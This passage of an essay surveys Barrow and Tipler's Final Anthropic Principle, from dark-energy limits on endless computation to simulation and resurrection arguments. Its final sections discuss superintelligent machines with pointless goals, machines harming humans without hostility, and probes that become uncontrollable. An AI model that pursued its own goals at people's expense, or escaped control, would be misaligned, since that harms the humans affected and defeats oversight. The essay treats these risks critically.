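In early 1998, two teams reported that an unknown repulsive force seemed to be pushing distant supernovae away (Quanta Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026). The simplest explanation is a positive cosmological constant. If that is correct, FAP is false by the book's own physics.

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman worked out what such a universe would be like for its inhabitants. They put the event horizon at about 18 billion light years. In just over two trillion years, light from beyond our local supercluster of galaxies will have stretched to wavelengths longer than the distance to the horizon, so nobody will be able to detect it. The energy and information that any civilisation can collect are therefore finite.

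The temperature also stops falling, because an accelerating universe has a faint radiation of its own. Vaas (2006), in *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, puts the temperature of this radiation at about 10⁻²⁹ kelvin. No machine can run colder without spending energy on refrigeration. If a civilisation could save all the mass-energy of the Galaxy until the universe had cooled that far, the book's limit would rise from 10⁸¹ bits to roughly 10¹¹⁰, which is enormous but still finite.

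Krauss and Starkman thought that life was doomed even without a cosmological constant. They argued that no machine could gather infinite energy in any expanding universe, because the machine's gravity reaches only so far and radiation thins out too quickly. They also rejected hibernation, because the sleeper needs an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break with nobody awake to repair it. A civilisation with a finite amount of matter also has a finite memory, so it must either keep erasing data, which uses energy, or shuffle the same data for ever. Vaas notes that these objections are less decisive if life is analogue, based on continuous quantities instead of separate bits.

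Krauss and Starkman's argument that intelligence cannot last for ever is stronger for a universe with a cosmological constant than for other universes. With a cosmological constant, it needs only the horizon and the minimum temperature. For other universes, it assumes that they expand at the same rate in all directions, which rules out shear, the energy source on which Barrow and Tipler had relied. Krauss and Starkman allowed that exotic gravitational effects, such as the creation of new universes, might offer a way out.

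In *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, Jaume Garriga, Viatcheslav Mukhanov and colleagues accepted that every civilisation must die and asked whether it could leave a message for another. In a universe with a positive cosmological constant, small regions should occasionally begin expanding rapidly again and later form galaxies. A durable container carrying the message might end up inside one. But black holes should appear out of empty space about e raised to the power 10¹²² times as often as such regions, and a civilisation would need to send more than that many containers to expect one to get through.

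### What slight shear can do

Barrow returned to the problem without Tipler in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* (Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik, 2003), which studied open universes with a slight shear. If nothing repulsive is present, the shear settles at a constant nonzero fraction of the expansion rate, and that fraction can be as small as one likes. Temperature differences therefore keep developing in the radiation, and a machine can keep drawing power from them.

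The amount of information processed can grow without limit even if the machine becomes less efficient over time. Let its efficiency fall as 1/t^γ, and let δ be a small positive number that depends on how slowly the stresses in the radiation fade. If γ equals δ, the amount of information processed grows as the logarithm of t. If γ is smaller, it grows as t^(δ−γ). This is a good answer to the claim that life must run out of energy in every expanding universe, although it covers only the processing of information, not how a civilisation would store a growing amount of it.

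The result holds only if space is open and infinite; a flat universe filled with ordinary matter loses its shear too quickly. There must also be no positive cosmological constant, nor any other lasting form of energy that makes the expansion accelerate, since either would smooth the shear away. Barrow and Hervik say that observations suggest a positive constant and that, if there is one, information processing will end. In 2003 Barrow still accepted the condition from page 668 and knew that the universe seemed not to meet it.

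### Tipler's defence

Tipler drew the opposite conclusion, that the acceleration cannot last. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) no longer treats the survival of life as a conjecture, but claims that the known laws of physics require the universe to be closed, life to survive until the universe ends, and knowledge to increase to infinity. Life would draw its energy from the universe's collapse. The total energy of a closed universe is zero, so as its gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, the energy available to life can rise without limit.

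Tipler's main premise is unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that the state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time. Because the rule works in both directions, he argues that the future determines the past as much as the past determines the future, and that the survival of life is one of the universe's goals. He attributes the acceleration of the universe's expansion to the excess of matter over antimatter. If he is right, the acceleration might end once life had consumed enough of the matter.

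Unitarity doesn't show that the universe has a goal or that life will survive to the end. On an ideal, frictionless billiard table, the positions and velocities of the balls a minute from now also determine where they are now, but that doesn't make the later arrangement a goal. The equations can be run backwards from a cold, empty universe just as well as from one full of life. Tipler needs separate reasons to think that the universe is closed and will collapse, and its accelerating expansion is evidence against a collapse unless the cause of the acceleration eventually goes away.

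### Is dark energy fading?

Recent measurements give some reason to think that dark energy, the name for whatever is making the universe's expansion accelerate, might be weakening. Cosmologists describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, w is always −1. In 2025, results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, suggested that w has been rising and is now above −1, which would mean that dark energy is getting weaker.

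According to *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026), the original evidence reached 4.2 sigma when combined with supernovae and the radiation from the big bang. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce so large a deviation about once in 37,000 trials. Physicists usually ask for 5 sigma before they claim a discovery, and the signal has not grown towards that. It depends on which data sets researchers combine:

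- *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) gives 3.2 sigma for one combination.
- *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which uses data from the South Pole Telescope, finds less than 3 sigma with two of the three main supernova samples.
- Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, add the distorted shapes of 25 million galaxies and find 2.4 sigma. If they assume that w never changes, they get −0.94, which is consistent with a cosmological constant.

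Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports further evidence that dark energy is changing, from a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars. The final results of the Dark Energy Survey, released in November 2026, also do not quite fit the standard theory. This evidence has appeared often enough to take seriously, but dark energy could still be a cosmological constant.

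Whether information processing can continue for ever depends less on whether dark energy changes than on what the change leads to. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) distinguishes three futures. Dark energy might regain its strength and tear everything apart, which would be worse for life than constant dark energy. It might fade towards zero, so that matter dominated the universe again. Or its density might become negative and make the universe collapse.

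If dark energy faded to zero, the main obstacle to Barrow and Hervik's scheme would disappear, but their machine would still fail in a flat universe. Measurements show that space is nearly flat, though they cannot exclude the slight negative curvature of an open universe. Matter thins out faster than curvature as space expands. If dark energy also faded faster than curvature, even a tiny negative curvature would eventually dominate the expansion, and the universe could approach the kind in which slight shear is enough to keep the machine running.

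A collapse would revive the other half of the 1986 scheme. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted one model of dark energy to the data and found a 93.8 percent preference for a future in which the density of dark energy becomes negative, which could end in collapse. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) also predicts a collapse, using a model that combines a light particle called an axion with a negative cosmological constant. Both results depend heavily on the model, and Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse a "remote possibility".

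A collapse alone would not be enough for an Omega Point. Barrow and Tipler also needed the universe to be finite and already filled with life, but a negative cosmological constant makes even an infinite universe collapse. Vaas adds that if dark energy is a uniform property of space, life probably could not manipulate it, and it is unclear whether life could still steer the collapse.

No measurement could show that the conditions for endless information processing hold exactly. A positive cosmological constant far too small to detect today would still dominate once everything else had thinned out, and would end processing, though later than a larger one would. Barrow and Hervik similarly warned, about their own result, that predictions for an infinite future can depend on the tiniest effect.

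## Barrow's later work and the book's influence on transhumanist and superintelligence thinking

After 1986 Tipler went on defending the Omega Point and built a theology on it, while Barrow wrote about advanced intelligence mostly in books and lectures for general readers. In these he offered many possibilities and seldom committed himself to one. The civilisations he imagined there get smaller rather than filling the universe.

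### A scale that runs inwards

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the power they use. A Type II civilisation uses the power output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses that of its galaxy. In *Impossibility* (1998), a book on the limits of science, Barrow proposed ranking civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) quotes Barrow's definitions and his ratings of humanity. The lengths below come from *Black Holes* (Vidal, 2011).

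| Type | What it manipulates | Rough size (metres) | Barrow's mark for humanity in 1998 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-minus | objects of its own size | 1 | reached long ago |
| II-minus | genes | 10⁻⁷ | reached in several respects |
| III-minus | molecules and their bonds | 10⁻⁹ | some abilities |
| IV-minus | single atoms | 10⁻¹¹ | only just entered |
| V-minus | atomic nuclei | 10⁻¹⁵ | "struggling to maintain" |
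| VI-minus | elementary particles | 10⁻¹⁸ | not yet |
| Omega-minus | the structure of space and time | 10⁻³⁵ | – |

A civilization does not have to reach the types in this order. People set off nuclear explosions in 1945 but did not position single atoms until about 1990. A civilization's rating also depends on what counts as manipulation. Gurses puts humanity at VI-minus already, because laboratories can set the spin of a single electron.

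Barrow looked inwards because work on large things needs huge amounts of energy, and work on small things had turned out to need less. This is true of computers up to a point. By Gurses's figures, the energy used per logical operation has fallen by a factor of about 500 billion since 1950, of which miniaturisation accounts for a factor of roughly 100,000. But the least energy needed to reset a random bit is kT ln 2, the bound Barrow and Tipler used in 1986, and it depends on temperature, not size.

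Confining a particle to a smaller space also takes more energy. By Gurses's formula, squeezing an electron into the width of an atom takes about 4 electronvolts, while squeezing a proton into the width of a small nucleus takes about 20 million. A machine might recover some of that energy, but there is no general rule that working at a smaller scale takes less energy. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives the example of particle accelerators, and concludes that a civilisation may advance along both scales at once.

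Vidal, a French philosopher, had already combined the two scales. He thought researchers looking for alien intelligence had largely ignored Barrow's scale, and he used it again in his book *The Beginning and the End* (2013). He argued that if civilisations keep moving down the scale, they should end up using black holes, the densest objects there are, for energy and perhaps for computing. A civilisation with the power of a star and control of spacetime might feed gas from a star into a black hole. From a distance this would look like an X-ray binary, a kind of system astronomers have already catalogued, so we may have seen such civilisations without recognising them.

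X-ray binaries also form naturally, and Vidal admits that it would be hard, if not impossible, to show that something we do not understand is artificial. He responds better to the worry that efficient civilisations would be too small to see, pointing out that human technology has steadily become more efficient while using more energy.

### Quiet civilisations and uncontrollable probes

In *Where is Everybody?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Barrow (2007) used his scale to explain why astronomers find no sign of other civilisations. He suggested that civilisations use less energy and leave fewer traces as they move down the scale, and that their probes might be the size of pinheads. This weakens the space-travel argument of 1986, because nobody has searched the Solar System for objects that small.

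Barrow does not seem to have said anything directly about the risks of AI. He comes closest in the same lecture, when he discusses why there may be no self-reproducing probes. One possibility among many, he says, is that a very wise civilisation foresaw that they would start to behave like a new living organism and might prove "ultimately uncontrollable". The 1986 book had rejected this explanation because no civilisation could stop all its members from launching probes. Barrow doesn't answer that objection, but he doesn't repeat the book's reassurances about losing control either. He also reports some astronomers' view that it is "pure fantasy" to expect high intelligence to bring high ethical principles.

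The explanation Barrow found most suggestive was that the Galaxy is dangerous. Comets, asteroids and bursts of radiation keep setting evolution back, and most planets lack a Jupiter or a large moon to shield them. This would make civilisations rare, which was also the conclusion of the 1986 argument, though for a different reason.

He also considered percolation, the mathematics of how a disease spreads through an orchard. The disease stays in patches if its chance of passing from one tree to the next is below a threshold, but soon infects the whole orchard if the chance is higher. Life might spread between stars in the same patchy way, leaving us in a gap. This model could fit settlers who often stay where they are, but it is a poor fit for the probes described in 1986, which rarely fail and each send out several copies.

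Barrow's most unusual suggestion was that very advanced beings might not be conscious. In his 2005 lecture *Life and the Universe*, he started with the example of a child catching a ball. The child can do this without solving equations because evolution has built the necessary knowledge of motion into the brain. Beings with a similar intuition for quantum physics could do advanced engineering without being aware of any science. In 2007 he went further, saying that consciousness might be a passing phase in evolution.

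If he was right, a machine could pass the book's Turing test without feeling anything, and the case for treating it as a person would need other evidence, which neither lecture offers. But Barrow still allowed that minds could run on computers. According to Physics World's *Science pushed to the limit*, he wrote in *Impossibility* that advanced beings who moved their minds into computers would have a gap in experience but probably would not be bothered by it.

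He also doubted that we should want superior beings to do our thinking for us. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2023) quotes a passage from *The Left Hand of Creation* (1983), by Barrow and Joseph Silk. The passage compares a civilisation that learns the secrets of the universe from aliens to a child who is given completed crossword puzzles. Barrow thought the search mattered more than the answer, because searching exercises the imagination. The same objection would apply to answers from a superintelligent machine.

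### Signs of a simulated universe

If computers can run minds, they can also run worlds with people in them. Barrow's 2007 essay *Living in a Simulated Universe* asked how those people might find out that they are in a simulation. An extract from *The infinite book* (Barrow, 2005), written for general readers, shows that he had reached the same conclusions two years earlier.

The essay builds on philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate minds like ours, almost none that can simulate them choose to, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. Barrow reports only the third. He assumes that once civilisations can simulate universes, simulated universes will soon greatly outnumber real ones, so a thinking being is more likely to be in a simulated one. To reach that conclusion,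 he would have to rule out the other two possibilities, but his own 2007 lecture suggests that technological civilisations may not survive for long, which makes the first look plausible.

Barrow expected simulators to take shortcuts. When Disney animates light on a lake, it uses rules of thumb that look right as long as nobody examines the result too closely, rather than calculating the scattering from quantum theory. A world simulated this way would occasionally show signs of being a simulation.

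Even careful simulators would probably understand physics incompletely. Small errors would build up until the simulation broke down, unless the simulators kept updating its laws, as software companies update home computers. Simulated astronomers might then find that the constants of nature were slowly drifting. If the simulators also used error-correcting codes, which detect and fix mistakes, the inhabitants would sometimes see sudden changes that broke the known laws.

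Barrow was particularly interested in drifting constants. He belonged to a team that in 2001 reported evidence that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, had changed over the history of the universe. But even a confirmed drift would be weak evidence of a simulation, because undiscovered physics could also cause it. A lack of glitches would not show that our world is real either, because simulators able to run conscious minds could presumably also remove the memory of a mistake.

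The physics blog Backreaction (2017) raises a difficulty for the shortcuts. Simulated people will do science, so the programmer has to track what each one is investigating and supply the right detail in time. Simulating everything in full would avoid this, but then a whole universe would have to fit inside part of another one. Either way, simulations require more computation, which weakens the assumption that they will vastly outnumber real universes.

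The essay also includes the ironic remark that simulators need feel no guilt about hurting their creatures, because the toy world isn't real. That excuse fails on the 1986 book's view of mind, which holds that all people are programs, whether simulated or not.

### Tipler's resurrection

Tipler relied on that view of mind in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), where he turned the Omega Point into a theory of God and the afterlife. He calls life at the Omega Point omnipotent and omniscient because it would control all matter and energy and store unlimited information. He argues that the machines of the far future, with unlimited computing power, could perfectly simulate everyone who has ever lived, and that these simulated people would be the same people, brought back to life.

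Most of the information about the dead may be lost by then. Tipler therefore proposes simulating every possible person, which he thinks feasible because a human being has only finitely many possible states. A brain stores 10¹⁵ bits by the book's higher estimate, which gives 2 to the power 10¹⁵ states, a number about 300 trillion digits long. An infinite memory could hold them all, but the plan is hopeless in an accelerating universe, where the whole Galaxy's energy would be enough to process at most about 10¹¹⁰ bits.

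The philosopher Graham Oppy criticises Tipler's Omega Point theory at length in *Colonising the Galaxies*. He calls its theological terms wordplay, because God is supposed to be a personal creator and a point at the edge of spacetime cannot be a person. He also notes that Tipler promises on the first page that modern physics will bring back the dead, but admits on page 305 that he does not yet believe in the Omega Point and considers himself an atheist.

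Oppy's main objection is that a simulation only represents a person. In his view, a computer model of a mind contains no consciousness, just as a model of a body contains no flesh and blood. The point about bodies is right, but the point about minds does not follow from it. A simulated calculator does add, although a simulated storm is not wet. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like addition or wetness, and Oppy treats the answer as obvious. He is also willing to consider that he might return as a robot that functions as he does. If a computer could be conscious while controlling a robot, it is hard to see why it must lose consciousness when the body and its surroundings are simulated too.

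Oppy's objection about identity is stronger, because it holds even if the simulated people are conscious. Future machines could build many copies of the same person, perhaps one for each minute of their life, and the copies cannot all be the original. If the information about the dead has been lost, only resemblance connects the copies to them. Oppy also asks why the owners of these computers would want to revive us. He accepts that superintelligent machines are physically possible but thinks they are unlikely to succeed us.

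### What Bostrom took from the book

The influence of *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* is easy to exaggerate, because later writers drew on the same sources. A writer who describes self-reproducing machines may have taken the idea from von Neumann, and one who hopes that life will last forever may have taken that hope from Dyson, as Vidal did. The idea Vidal clearly took from Barrow is the 1998 scale, not the probes or the final anthropic principle (FAP).

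The 1986 book directly influenced Bostrom, who helped write *The Transhumanist FAQ* in 1999, a guide to the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits, and later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) credits Barrow and Tipler with bringing anthropic reasoning to a wider audience, but complains that they "compounded the terminological disorder" by inventing new anthropic principles, some of which have little to do with the way our existence filters what we observe. According to a published summary of his lecture *Problems and paradoxes in anthropic reasoning* (Bostrom, 2013), he linked their version of the subject to a decline in its reputation.

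His best criticism is in the book's third chapter, *Anthropic Principles*. Barrow and Tipler's weak anthropic principle (WAP) refers to carbon-based life, but an observer could be made of something else without contradiction, so the principle is not the tautology they claim it is. Carter had meant his own version to cover any civilisation, including a future non-human one on Earth. Restricting the principle to carbon is a strange slip, because their book elsewhere leaves carbon out of the definition of life so that machines can qualify.

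The same chapter dismisses FAP as "pure speculation", partly disguised by being called a principle. It also shows that FAP predates the book, since Tipler published a version on his own in 1982 and Barrow did the same in 1983.

But Bostrom thought FAP contained a good question. In *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*, Ćirković and Bostrom drop the claim that intelligence must arise and keep the claim that, once it exists, it will never die out. They call this the final anthropic hypothesis and treat it as refutable by observation. They also separate two meanings that FAP combines: that one particular civilisation lasts for ever, or that every civilisation dies but new ones always replace it. The first meaning is the relevant one for the future of humanity and its descendants.

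They conclude that a positive cosmological constant refutes the hypothesis if life is confined to a single universe. The remaining hope is to escape to another. In some theories of inflation, our universe is one of a great many bubbles, and a civilisation might build a wormhole to a younger one before its own runs down.

This brings back the space-travel argument on a larger scale. If civilisations can move between bubbles, and some bubbles are far older than ours, why has nobody arrived? Perhaps travel between bubbles is impossible, in which case intelligence dies out. Or new bubbles may form faster than any civilisation can colonise them, so most stay empty. Ćirković and Bostrom think the puzzle makes endless survival less likely.

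### Heirs, or rivals with other goals

In *AI's Will Save Us All*, Tipler (2015) still held the 1986 view that intelligent machines are our heirs and we need not fear them. He argued that machines will settle space because the Sun will eventually destroy the Earth and carbon-based bodies are unsuited to living elsewhere. He expected programmers to achieve human-level AI within twenty years. He wrote that people who want to join the machines can become "human downloads", minds copied into computers, and that everyone who wants to survive will eventually have to do this.

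Tipler gives two reasons not to fear AIs. The psychologist Steven Pinker found that violence declines as technological civilisation advances, and Tipler attributes this to science, which depends on a peaceful exchange of ideas. Tipler also argues that AIs will have this scientific attitude from the start and no tribal past, since otherwise they could not adapt to space. But Pinker's evidence is about humans. Surviving in space takes engineering skill, and scientists who cooperate with one another have often built weapons to use on other people.

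His other reason is that machines will have the whole universe to expand into, so they will leave the Earth for good. But a few paragraphs earlier he says that they may take the Moon or Mars apart. Machines that dismantle planets for material would need a reason to spare the Earth, which is much easier to reach than an empty galaxy thousands of years' travel away. The offer of downloading does not remove the danger either, because a person who accepts it may die and leave a copy if Oppy is right about identity.

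Bostrom agrees with Tipler about how much is at stake. In *Astronomical Waste*, he argues that the part of the universe within reach could support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay in colonising it is a very large loss. Yet he concludes that we should put safety before speed. If colonised space would support life for ten billion years, a century's delay would lose about one part in a hundred million of the total, while a one percent risk of never colonising it would mean an expected loss of one part in a hundred. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase now usually mean the loss from a failed or flawed expansion, not from a late one.

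Barrow and Tipler did not distinguish a flawed expansion from a good one. Their three conditions for life to last for ever concern only how much information is processed and stored, not what it is for. A superintelligent machine that spent eternity calculating the digits of π, and stored every one, would satisfy all three. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, so a machine far cleverer than us might have an equally pointless goal. Such a machine could be our successor in every sense that FAP requires, yet its future could contain nothing that we, or perhaps anyone, would value.

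An intelligent machine could also harm us without hating us. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, compares us to ants in the way of a human project. The people running it have nothing against ants, but they are more powerful and have other goals. Barrow and Tipler's advice to treat intelligent machines well might keep the peace with machines that want much the same things as we do, but it gives no protection against a machine that has no grievance and needs the land we live on.
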